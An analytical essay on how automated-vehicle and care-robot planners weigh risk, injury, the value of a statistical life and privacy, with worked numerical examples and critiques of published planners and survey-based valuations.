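To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach. If a cyclist could only be hit outside her area, for example because she has run a red light, she is responsible. Drivers also get a small *r* however well they behave, because their vehicles create most of the danger on the road. A car that could hit the one in front is also assigned more responsibility, since it can do more to prevent the crash. The researchers hoped that the term would discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated cars that they know will stop. They admit that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

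The formula printed in 2022 has a more serious problem. It divides the average risk by the number of road users, *n*, but does not divide the responsibility term. With three road users and a pedestrian whose *r* is 0.5, her risk enters the sum with a factor of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The planner would then rate a trajectory as better the more danger it put her in. Using the same weight for both terms prevents this only if *r* is below 1/*n*, though Geisslinger and colleagues believed it was enough. In the dissertation, Geisslinger recognises the danger and divides the responsibility term by *n* as well. The factor becomes (1 − 0.5)/3 = 1/6, so her risk counts half as much as anyone else's, and the factor can no longer be negative.

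### Risk against speed

In ordinary driving, the planner adds penalties for slow progress and discomfort to the penalty for risk, so that the car does not stay parked. A large enough gain in time can then outweigh a small increase in the risk to somebody. In one simulated example, a car on a country road is stuck behind a scooter while trucks approach in the other lane. The planner allows more risk the further the car falls below its target speed, and the car overtakes.

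The maximum acceptable risk limits this trade. With a maximum of one in ten million, the same car stays behind the scooter. If no trajectory stays within the maximum, the planner chooses among those available by risk alone, ignoring time and comfort. In Geisslinger's simulations, adding a maximum of 10⁻⁵ cut the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a larger improvement than any he got by changing how the risk was distributed. A stricter maximum of 10⁻⁶ raised the total to 12.73. He suspects that this results from the simulation, in which other vehicles do not brake for a car that slows down.

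### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and some written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They gave equal weights to average risk, equality and maximin in the ethical planner, and left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed tracks whatever the car did.

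Since most risks were close to zero, the researchers looked at the hundred highest for each group. The ethical planner exposed the car itself to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other road users to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The crashes in the simulation supported this less clearly, because the two planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

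For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey: 0.53 for average risk, 0.35 for maximin and 0.12 for equality. He also tested planners that used a single principle. The harm from all the simulated crashes came to:

| Planner | The car itself | Other road users | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
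| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three ("ethical") | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Switching from the selfish to the ethical planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91. Harm to the car using the planner rose by 0.51, while harm to the remaining road users, mostly people in other vehicles, rose about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23. Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, which leaves out the larger increase for other road users.

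The plain utilitarian planner had the lowest total harm and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the ethical planner did. Adding equality and maximin reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. Maximin on its own was nearly as harmful as ignoring risk altogether, and it was worse for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner, although its purpose is to protect whoever is worst off. This fits the worked example, in which ignoring probability led the car to accept likely collisions to avoid unlikely ones.

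On this scale, a total of 15 is roughly fifteen serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios, so the ethical and utilitarian planners differ by less than a third of one injury, and a single crash could reverse their order. The gap between planners that take risk into account and the standard one is much larger and probably real.

The survey weights are also a problem because the survey and the planner define harm differently. Participants saw harm as an amount, running up to the greatest possible injury, while the planner defines it as the probability of serious injury. Someone who gave up a lot to prevent a harm of 1.0 may well have been thinking of death, but the planner applies her weight to that probability instead.

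The test also has limits that running more of these scenarios would not fix. Real drivers brake when a car pulls out, and real pedestrians may learn to exploit a cautious car, but in the simulation a vehicle behind could slowly run into a car that had stopped. The simulated car also followed its planned trajectory perfectly. Many of the scenarios were deliberately extreme, so the totals do not predict injuries per kilometre on ordinary roads. The harm in the table is calculated, not observed in hospitals, so the test cannot show whether the harm formula is right.

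When the Technical University of Munich announced the planner (TUM, 2023), the researchers had validated it only in simulations and planned to test it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. A research planner like this is no evidence either way about whether the cars companies already operate use an explicit term for the risk to other people.

### A weight for each class of road user

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, estimate harm in a similar way. They multiply the change in a road user's velocity by a constant for her vulnerability, then average over the possible results of an action to get an expected harm *hᵢ*. Their utilitarian rule picks the action with the smallest sum of expected harms. A variant gives each road user a weight:

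choose the action *a* that minimises Σ *wᵢ* *hᵢ*(*a*)

Evans and colleagues take the weights from a "valence", which reflects how strongly society thinks a kind of road user should be protected. The categories can include age and gender as well as type of road user, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues exclude personal characteristics entirely.

In the two-path example, suppose the person facing the risk of 0.24 on path B is a cyclist and the other two are drivers. Without weights, path A totals 0.30 and path B 0.26, so the car takes path B. If the cyclist's risk has a weight of 2, path A totals 0.40 and path B 0.50, so the car takes path A. Any weight above about 1.29 changes the decision. Geisslinger's planner reaches the same result by penalising unequal risk, whoever bears more of it. Class weights require the designers to say openly that cyclists count for more, which makes that choice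 easier to inspect and to object to.

The weight may count a cyclist's vulnerability twice, because vulnerability already raises her expected harm through the constant and can also raise her valence. This is not necessarily a mistake, since Evans and colleagues intend the valence to correct decisions that would be unacceptable if only physical harm counted. But a designer would need a reason for the extra protection beyond the fact that cyclists are easily hurt. To set the weights, Evans and colleagues suggest choosing standard cases, agreeing on the right result in each, and looking for numbers that produce those results. Numbers chosen this way summarise judgements people have already made, so they can't independently support those judgements.

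Evans and colleagues use these sums only when every action leads to a collision. Otherwise, the valences make the car keep more distance from those with stronger claims. Evans and colleagues also describe a rule that minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. Because expected harm includes probability, this rule avoids the problem with Geisslinger's maximin term. When the chance of the bad collision on path B falls to 0.001, the largest expected harm is 0.01 on path B and 0.10 on path A, so the car takes path B, provided all these harms are below the threshold.

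### Planners since 2025

Recent work has mostly questioned what the sum should include. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging trajectories by the reasons of the people they affect, including policymakers and others who are not on the road. These people may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently, so many of them could have reason to reject even a low-risk trajectory. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues that cars should anticipate ethical problems in everyday driving, before a dangerous situation develops. It also describes a planner that, instead of using weights, ranks road users by priority and reduces collision risk for each in that order. This avoids having to decide how much a cyclist's risk counts relative to a driver's, but if the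 cyclist ranks higher, a tiny gain for the cyclist can outweigh any loss to the driver.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) raises a problem that affects every formula above. Geisslinger's planner calculates a separate risk for each road user, but always from what the car can detect and predict. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a second cyclist whom a van hides from the car, the car may treat the first cyclist as responsible for a danger she was trying to escape. The 2026 planner can switch between the perspectives of different road users when it minimises risk. In tests, the risks calculated from other road users' perspectives generally differed from those calculated from the car's. The car also drove more conservatively when others would have found its planned movements hard to predict.

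## Putting a value on life and injury

Geisslinger's planner gives a fatal collision and a serious but survivable one the same score, because he and his colleagues did not want to rank death against disability. Governments do rank them, by giving each a monetary value. A transport department deciding whether to build a crash barrier adds up the value of the deaths and injuries it would prevent and compares the total with the barrier's cost. Robot designers could use the same values.

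### How a small risk becomes ten million dollars

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, the risk will kill one of them. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million to avoid that one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. For each person the calculation is

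willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which of the 10,000 people would have died. None of them has put a price on their own life. The U.S. Department of Transportation explains in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) that the figure is the value of reductions in risk, not of life as such.

The calculation assumes that people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk. The department accepts this for small risks, but says it no longer holds once the payment takes up a substantial part of someone's income. Otherwise a person who pays $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would also pay $10 million to escape certain death, and very few people have that much.

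In the 1960s and 1970s, agencies valued a life by the victim's expected earnings instead. That method gives a retired person's life almost no value. The department's broader reason for dropping it is that people do not value their family and friends mainly for what they earn.

### Evidence from wages and surveys

Most of the evidence now comes from wages. If a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise identical job, its workers are accepting $10 million per expected death. Jobs are rarely identical otherwise, so researchers have to separate pay for danger from pay for skill or unpleasant hours. They also have to assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. Some newer studies follow people who change jobs, so that each comparison reflects one person's preferences.

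Researchers also look at what people buy, such as helmets and safer cars. A helmet's price is a poor guide to how much the buyer values safety, because someone who pays $50 for one might have been willing to pay $300.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by describing a risk exactly in a survey and asking people what they would pay to reduce it. But the answers are hypothetical and often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Someone who offers $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $700 to remove one of 2 in 10,000 has given two values for a statistical life, $5 million and $3.5 million.

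For its 2013 guidance, the U.S. Department of Transportation found fifteen wage studies that used a complete census of deaths at work. It averaged nine of them to get $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. It excluded two others because their estimates, $21.65 million and $36.17 million, were implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The exclusion may well be right, but it is partly a judgement about which values are plausible. One study's author agreed that his estimates were very high.

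The U.S. Department of Transportation has used this method ever since. In *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, Putnam and Coes (2021) told the department's analysts to update the figure each year for prices and real incomes. The department's first figure, from 1993, was $2.5 million (Gribbin, 2008, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*). The value for 2012 was $9.1 million. It is now $14.2 million, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026). The rise since 2012 reflects inflation and higher earnings, not new evidence about how people trade money for safety.

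TRL, the transport research group that did much of the original British work on costing road casualties, published *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* in 2021. The report dates the United Kingdom's method to the 1990s and calls for an update.

### Injuries as fractions of a death

The department values an injury as a fraction of a death. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the American regulator of trucks and buses, gives the same fractions as the department's 2016 guidance. The dollar values below are these fractions of $14.2 million, the current value of a death.

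| Injury | Fraction of a death | Value | Smallest number that outweighs one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 334 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 22 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 10 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 4 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 2 |

Since 333 × 0.003 = 0.999 and 334 × 0.003 = 1.002, a robot that adds up these values will let one person die to spare 334 people a minor injury. (Whether small harms to many people can outweigh a death at all is a separate moral question.)

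The same exchange rate applies to probabilities, so it matters even though a street robot will never have 334 people in front of it. If the robot must either definitely cause Ben a minor injury or expose Ana to a 1 in 334 chance of death, it will choose the risk to Ana, because 1/334 is slightly less than 0.003.

The number 334 is approximate because it comes from a rounded fraction. A fraction that rounds to 0.003 could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.0035, so the number of minor injuries needed to outweigh one death could be anywhere from about 286 to 400. The number also depends on which costs the analyst includes. An older government table, in *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, uses the full cost of crashes and values a minor injury at 0.0028 of a death, which means 358 minor injuries outweigh one death.

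FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work, legal costs, traffic delays and property damage to the values in the table. For large trucks, this brings the average cost of a crash to $15,230,414 if it is fatal and $49,398 if nobody is hurt, so 309 crashes without injuries cost more than one fatal crash. The total may help an agency decide which regulation to write first, but a robot that minimised it would kill someone to prevent enough property damage and traffic delays.

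Even without the added costs, these fractions can reverse a decision by Geisslinger's planner. Suppose one path carries a 5% chance of killing a cyclist and another a 20% chance of injuring her seriously but not fatally. On his scale, the paths score 0.05 and 0.20, so a planner that minimises only her risk takes the path that may kill her. With the department's fractions, the scores are 0.05 and 0.20 × 0.105 = 0.021, so the planner takes the path that may injure her.

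### Quality-adjusted life years

The department bases its injury values on quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction of 1. One way to find the fraction is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If they say seven, each year with the condition counts as 0.7. The department would have preferred to use what people would pay to avoid each kind of injury, but such estimates do not exist for the whole range of injuries.

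An injury's fraction is the average share of remaining quality-adjusted life that a person loses to the injury. Someone with forty healthy years left loses 0.003 × 40 = 0.12 years of full health to a minor injury, or about six weeks. The department also discounts future years by 4% a year, so later losses count for less.

A designer could go further and use QALYs to compare people's deaths. The robot would then try to save the most healthy years instead of the most lives. Suppose it can save either one young woman with sixty healthy years left or five older people with ten each. It saves the young woman, because sixty years is more than the others' combined fifty. The choice changes if the designer applies a discount rate, which economists normally use to compare present and future costs. At a rate of 4%, her sixty years count as about 22.6 and the five older people's years as about 40.6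 in total, so the robot saves the five.

Counting quality-adjusted life years also puts disabled people at a disadvantage, including anyone disabled in an earlier collision. If a robot can save only one of two people, each with forty years left, and one has a condition with a quality weight of 0.7, it counts 28 years for her and 40 for the other person, and lets her die.

A designer can use QALYs for injuries without accepting this. The U.S. Department of Transportation gives every death the same value, whatever the person's age or income. When a rule particularly affects infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, analysts do not change the value but tell decision-makers who would benefit. The arithmetic alone does not support valuing all deaths equally. If an injury takes away 0.593 of a life, someone already living with its effects seems to have only 0.407 left to lose. But how bad it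 is to lose the use of one's legs is a different question from how much it matters that a person who cannot walk stays alive. A designer can answer the first with a QALY weight and still count everyone's death equally, and some official rules for self-driving cars forbid counting deaths unequally.

Children are a further difficulty because wage studies cover only working-age adults. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American regulator of household products, adopted separate guidance for them. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) points out that children have no wages, do not control money and may not understand the risks. Commissioner Trumka welcomed the change in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*.

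The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and said the previous policy had double-counted children's lives (CPSC, 2026). Its Federal Register notice cites a commenter's complaint that the evidence came from only five articles, which used four surveys. That criticism of the doubled figure is fair, but the adult figure is no better supported for children, since no wage study includes them. Using the adult figure for everyone makes most sense as a decision to count people equally.

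### A car that minimises "utility cost to society"

In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) built a valuation of this kind into a simulated car, though without using money. The car brakes too late to stop before a rigid barrier, and must either hit it or steer into a lane with zero to four pedestrians. The 45 cases combine these pedestrian counts with zero to two people in the car and approach speeds of 12, 16 or 20 metres per second. Everyone counts equally, and the car takes the path with the lowest "utility cost to society".

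Pickering and Burnham based the cost on two physical quantities. For people in the car, they used how far the car's front would crumple, which they estimated with a simple spring model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. For pedestrians, they used the speed of impact. They divided each quantity into five levels of severity, weighted 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, so that the car would give high priority to avoiding the worst crashes. A crash that falls between two levels gets a mixture of their weights, and the car multiplies the result by the number of people.

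Comparing damage to a car with a pedestrian's injuries requires a way to convert one into the other. Pickering and Burnham match their two scales at the middle level, which is roughly the point where crumpling starts to reach the passengers for a car, and an impact at about 56 kilometres per hour for a pedestrian. They describe shallower crumpling as low risk. But in the British accident data they cite, every pedestrian hit between 50 and 60 kilometres per hour was severely injured or died. The scale therefore probably gives too little weight to harm to pedestrians compared with harm to passengers.

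With two people on board, the published costs are:

| Speed before braking | Barrier | One pedestrian | Two pedestrians | Three pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 1.8 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 16 m/s | 38.0 | 13.4 | 26.8 | 40.2 |
| 20 m/s | 390.2 | 238.2 | 476.4 | 714.7 |

The car steers into a single pedestrian at every speed. At 16 metres per second it also steers into two pedestrians. Pickering and Burnham write in their commentary that it hits the barrier in that case, but their summed results match the table.

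The published barrier cost at 20 metres per second, 390.2, appears to be a mistake. The reported crumple depth lies between the third and fourth levels, with shares of 0.2946 and 0.7054 respectively. The formula therefore gives 2 × (0.2946 × 36 + 0.7054 × 576) ≈ 834. Swapping the two shares gives the published figure. With the corrected cost, the car would steer into two or even three pedestrians to spare its two passengers. It would hit them at about 62 kilometres per hour, and in the accident data half of the pedestrians hit at more than 60 died.

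The steep weights contribute to this. If the five levels had weights of 1 to 5 instead, the corrected cost would be 7.4 for the barrier and 10.1 for the three pedestrians, so the car would hit the barrier. Weights meant to prevent severe crashes can make the car hit more people, because they magnify a modest difference in estimated severity until it outweighs a difference in the number of people hit.

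Pickering and Burnham compared this rule with one that never changes course, which they call deontological and attribute to Immanuel Kant. Over the fifteen cases with one passenger, the total cost was 1,096 under the utilitarian rule and 1,406 under the other. With two passengers, the totals were 1,531 and 2,150. The utilitarian rule could not have done worse, because the comparison uses the same cost that the rule minimises. About three-quarters of its advantage comes from cases in which the other lane is empty, where any sensible driver would change lanes, including one who thinks it wrong to steer into a pedestrian.

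### Whether every safety decision sets a price anyway

Many people object that a life cannot have a price. Defenders of the value of a statistical life reply that safety decisions imply a price even when nobody states one. If a city turns down a $5 million barrier that would prevent one expected death, it has in effect valued preventing that death at less than $5 million. An explicit number also helps to allocate a budget sensibly. If one programme prevents a death for every $50 million and another for every $2 million, spending $100 million would prevent two deaths through the first or fifty through the second.

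In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It had been using about $11.7 million per life. The agency argued that the old figures suggested more certainty than the evidence justified, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). In The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026), the economist Marshall Burke says that the agency now values life at zero, and an agency spokesperson replies that not monetising a health effect is different from not valuing it.

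The spokesperson is right about the logic. The Clean Air Act largely directs the agency to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health, and Mondaq credits the act with unparalleled public health benefits. But when officials compare costs with benefits, they can easily overlook a benefit that has no number. Drawing on her own time at the agency, McCabe (2026) argues in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* that decision-makers now have no clear way to make the comparison.

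The defenders' reply is stronger for a robot than for an agency. Officials can discuss a case without settling on an exchange rate, but a planner that adds a penalty for delay to a penalty for risk already contains one. If a car accepts an extra one in ten million chance of killing someone to save ten seconds, and its designers value an hour at $20, the ten seconds are worth about 5.6 cents. The trade implies a value of about $560,000 for a statistical life, a small fraction of the official $14.2 million. At the official value, the added risk is worth $1.42, so the calculation would show the designers that the car gives too much weight to saving time. The official value is well suited to such decisions because the risks are tiny and fall on people nobody can identify in advance.

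### When the robot faces particular people

The objection to pricing life is often weaker in an emergency, because the price doesn't change the robot's choice. If one path leads to 0.2 expected deaths and another to 0.3, the robot chooses the first whether a life is valued at a thousand dollars or a billion. The price matters only if the robot also counts something else, such as delay or property damage, and designers can leave those out when lives are at stake.

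Richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk. In some estimates cited by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% for every 1% increase in income; in others, it rises by about 1.5%. A robot that used each person's own willingness to pay would therefore protect the rich first. Designers can avoid this by using a single national value, as the department does. An economist may object that this value no longer measures what each person would pay, but it counts everyone equally.

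The injury fractions are harder to defend at the scene of an accident, because they do not cancel out as a price for life does. They are averages over many people and injuries, so if Ben's sprained wrist counts as minor, it scores 0.003 whether or not he works with his hands. An average is reasonable for a regulation that will affect millions of people, because individual differences roughly balance out, but it can misjudge the harm to one person such as Ben.

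The size of the risk is an even greater problem. A pedestrian in the path of a fast car may have a one in two chance of dying. Multiplying that chance by $14.2 million gives $7.1 million, but in its guidance the department calls a constant value inappropriate for risks much larger than those people ordinarily pay to reduce. Few people would accept an even chance of death for $7.1 million. So the wage studies don't justify a robot weighing such a risk against money, for example when deciding whether to hit a pedestrian to save an expensive cargo.

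Designers write the software long before anyone steps into the road, when no victim can be identified and the risk to each person is small. Choosing a policy for a whole fleet on that basis is reasonable if the people exposed to the risk also benefit from it. But the workers in the wage studies knew something of the danger when they took their jobs, and they received the extra pay themselves. The pedestrian has not agreed to the risk and will receive nothing for it, so the pay those workers accepted for their risk is not evidence that she would accept hers.

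## Putting a value on privacy

The U.S. Department of Transportation publishes a value for a death and for each grade of injury, but not for the harm of being watched in the bath. A designer who wants a care robot to weigh privacy against safety in a single total has to find a value for privacy elsewhere.

Companies already send robots with cameras into private homes. In the summer of 2026, Tau Robotics began a pilot in San Francisco, open to 1,000 households, in which a humanoid robot vacuums, cleans kitchen counters and takes out the trash for $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that technicians supervise the robots remotely through virtual-reality goggles that show the inside of the customer's home, and that Tau trains its AI on the video. Another household robot, the $20,000 1X NEO, can do only the simplest tasks alone. According to BGR's *Your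 Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the owner must book a session for anything harder, and an employee in California then operates the robot and can see and hear what is around it. These robots do housework rather than care work, but Yap (2026), in *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces*, reports that humanoids could soon serve as companions for older people and that experts are worried about privacy.

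### A camera in the bathroom

Suppose a care robot works in the flat of an elderly woman called Clara, who has a serious fall in the bathroom on 1 day in 2,000. If the robot films the bathroom, it can call for help at once. This averts 0.2 units of harm per fall, where one unit is the harm of a serious injury. (All these numbers are made up.) Filming therefore gains

0.2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0001 units a day

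and the robot films whenever the price of a day's lost privacy is lower than that. At a price of 0.00005 it films, and at 0.0002 it leaves the camera off.

The weight given to privacy sets an exchange rate between filming and injury. At 0.0001 units a day, 10,000 days of filming, or about 27 years, count as exactly as bad as one serious injury. At 0.001 units a day, it takes less than three years. The right weight cannot be determined from statistics about falls. Someone chose it, perhaps by trying different values until the robot seemed to behave sensibly, without ever working out how many years of filming would equal an injury.

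The weight continues to make decisions when circumstances change. Suppose the price is 0.0002, so the camera is off, and Clara starts taking a drug that raises her chance of a fall to 1 in 500 a day. Filming now gains 0.0004 units a day and the robot turns the camera on, although nobody has asked Clara about it. (If safety had absolute priority over privacy, the robot would have filmed her from the first day.)

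### What people accept and what they pay

A designer could estimate the value of privacy from what people give up to keep something private. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested this with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, who received a gift card for answering a short survey. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous, while the other was worth $12 but let the researchers link the shopper's name to whatever she bought with it. Some shoppers were given one card and could swap it for the other, and the rest chose between the two.

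| How the shopper got her card | Share who ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous $10 card and could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, with the identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the identified $12 card and could swap | 9.7% |

All four groups had the same two options, and swapping took almost no effort. In a fifth group the anonymous card was worth more, and 95.7% chose it, so the shoppers evidently understood the choice. The effect of the starting card was far too large to be due to chance. The effect of the order was weaker and less certain.

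To estimate the price of anonymity, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose it valued it at $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing. The average was then $1.04 for shoppers who started with anonymity and $0.19 for those who had to pay for it. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with about 2.9 for ordinary private goods. The dollar amounts mean little, because a woman who would have refused $200 is also counted at $2. It matters more to a designer that the same loss of privacy has at least two prices, and the experiment gives no reason to call either the true one.

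A gap of this size could decide whether the robot films Clara. If a serious injury is worth $1,491,000, as in the American transport figures, then 0.0001 units is about $149. Suppose Clara would pay up to $40 a day to get rid of a camera that was already there, but would want 5.5 times as much, or $220 a day, to let one in. If the designers use the first figure, the robot films her. If they use the second, it doesn't. (The ratio for bathrooms may well differ from the ratio for shopping.)

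Acquisti and colleagues also suggest that people who feel they have little privacy value it less, and so give up more of it. A woman who has spent years on a hospital ward might name a low price because she is used to being seen, and a robot using that price would then film her more than other patients. Economists often say that people who give their data away show how little they value it, or that they don't know what they are giving away. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, uses another experiment to show the limits of both explanations.

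A high price may not reflect how much a person values privacy. Acquisti and colleagues cite a suggestion by Shane Frederick, a professor of marketing, that sellers name high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale. If he is right, Clara's $220 is a refusal, but the robot treats it as an offer and films her as soon as the expected benefit exceeds that amount.

### How much a published result reveals

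Computer scientists have a measure of privacy that does not depend on anyone's preferences. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Suppose the robot company has 10,000 elderly customers like Clara and publishes the number who fell in the bathroom each month, which is about 150. Someone who knew about all the other customers could work out from the exact number whether Clara fell. The company therefore adds random noise before publishing. Its method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible published results,

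P(result in S, with Clara's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without Clara's data)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged, and for every other customer. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much difference one person's data can make to what the company publishes. When ε is 0, her data make no difference at all. When ε is 0.1, they can make a result at most about 1.105 times as likely. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that Clara had fallen could then become at most 52.5% sure. With ε = 1, he could become 73% sure.

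Stronger privacy here makes the published count less accurate. With the usual kind of noise, the count is off by 1/ε on average, so by 10 customers when ε is 0.1 and by 1 when ε is 1. The values of ε also add up over repeated publications, so twelve monthly counts at 0.1 each guarantee only an ε of 1.2 for the year, which is weaker protection. Somebody has to choose how much accuracy to give up for privacy, so setting ε also involves an exchange rate between the two.

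Engineers can also train a model with differential privacy, which limits how much it can reveal about any one home. *Robots as AI Double Agents* (Shome, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) found that researchers had applied little of this work to robotics. The guarantee also covers only the trained model, so a technician who watches the original video to label it for training sees Clara however small ε is.

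### A penalty for looking

Shome and colleagues put privacy directly into the planning of a robot's movements. An ordinary planner looks for the shortest path. Theirs takes each stretch of the path on which the robot's camera sees a private area and multiplies its length by a privacy weight *w*. It divides the length of every other stretch by *w*:

cost = *w* × (length with a private area in view) + (1/*w*) × (length with none in view)

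With *w* = 2, a metre in view of Clara's bathroom counts as 2 and a metre out of view counts as 0.5, so the robot will travel up to four metres out of view to avoid one metre in view. The ratio between the two is *w*², so a designer who sets *w* to 10 because privacy seems ten times as important as distance makes it a hundred times as important.

The researchers tested the planner in simulation on a robot with a camera on its wrist or head. The private areas were spheres with a radius of 40 centimetres around people's heads. When three people stood opposite the robot, an ordinary planner had at least one of these areas in view for about a quarter of the path on average, because its cost function didn't penalise this. With a privacy weight above 1, the share fell below 0.25% in every setting, and the paths stayed fairly short.

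Whoever deploys the robot can also reverse the weight on privacy, so that the robot is rewarded for looking at people. In the mildest version, the camera had people in view for more than 58% of the path on average, yet the path was less than 1.4 times its ordinary length. An owner who judged the robot only by how well it did its job might not notice that it was watching people.

The formula measures the robot's movement, so a robot that stops with its camera pointing at the bath incurs no further penalty. A sphere around someone's head also does not cover the papers on the table. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told CBS News that household robots could record receipts and bills.

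### The unwanted observer

Suppose Clara has said that nobody may watch her in the bathroom. While the robot stands at the door, a technician opens its live camera feed, watches her for a minute and saves nothing. The path penalty is zero because the robot has not moved, and ε is zero because the company has published nothing. If we count the live feed as a publication, no finite ε covers it, but the same would be true if Clara had invited him to watch. Perhaps she would have accepted $5 for the minute, but that would be the price of her permission, which he did not ask for.

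Most people would say that the technician wronged Clara even if she never finds out. A utilitarian can reply that watching her did no harm unless it had some effect, and that companies should forbid it because secrets come out and destroy trust. That is a good reason to forbid it, but the wrong then depends on the chance of discovery, so a technician who hides what he did well does less wrong than a careless one.

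### Ten thousand users against one resident

Suppose the company also wants to use Clara's footage to train its other robots. Each of its 10,000 users would gain 0.00001 units from the improvement, and the designers value Clara's loss of privacy at 0.05 units. The total gain is 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 units, twice her loss, so under the rule the company would use the footage. At the transport department's values, each user would gain the equivalent of about $15, and Clara would lose the equivalent of about $75,000.

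Clara refuses, but her refusal does not affect the calculation. The designers could count her distress at being overruled as a further harm, but enough extra users would outweigh that too. With 4,000 users, the total gain is 0.04 and the footage stays private, but with 6,000 the gain is 0.06 and the company uses it. It is hard to see why Clara should have less say over pictures of herself in the bathroom because the company has more customers.

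A defender might answer that Clara is a user too, so if the company reuses footage from everyone, she gains almost 0.1 units from the other 9,999 homes and loses only 0.05. This is a better argument than the total alone, because Clara gets something in return. But it assumes that footage from the ten-thousandth bathroom improves the robots as much as footage from the first, which is unlikely. It also does not justify the company deciding for her that the exchange is worthwhile.

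Tau already offers a commercial version of this exchange. Song (2026) reports in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that customers cannot opt out of recording, and that the company trains its models on unblurred footage of their homes. According to The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), the recording is the reason for the low price, the robot films bathrooms only if the customer agrees, and deleting footage later does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Tau's customers get a cheap clean and can decline the service, but Clara may depend on her robot to stay in her own home, and would then be less free to refuse.

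### Consent and the norms of a setting

If Clara agrees to the filming, the main objection to it disappears, even though the camera, the pictures and the people who see them are the same. Her agreement gives the company permission to have the information without reducing how much of it leaves the bathroom, which is a reason to doubt that the loss of privacy is a quantity.

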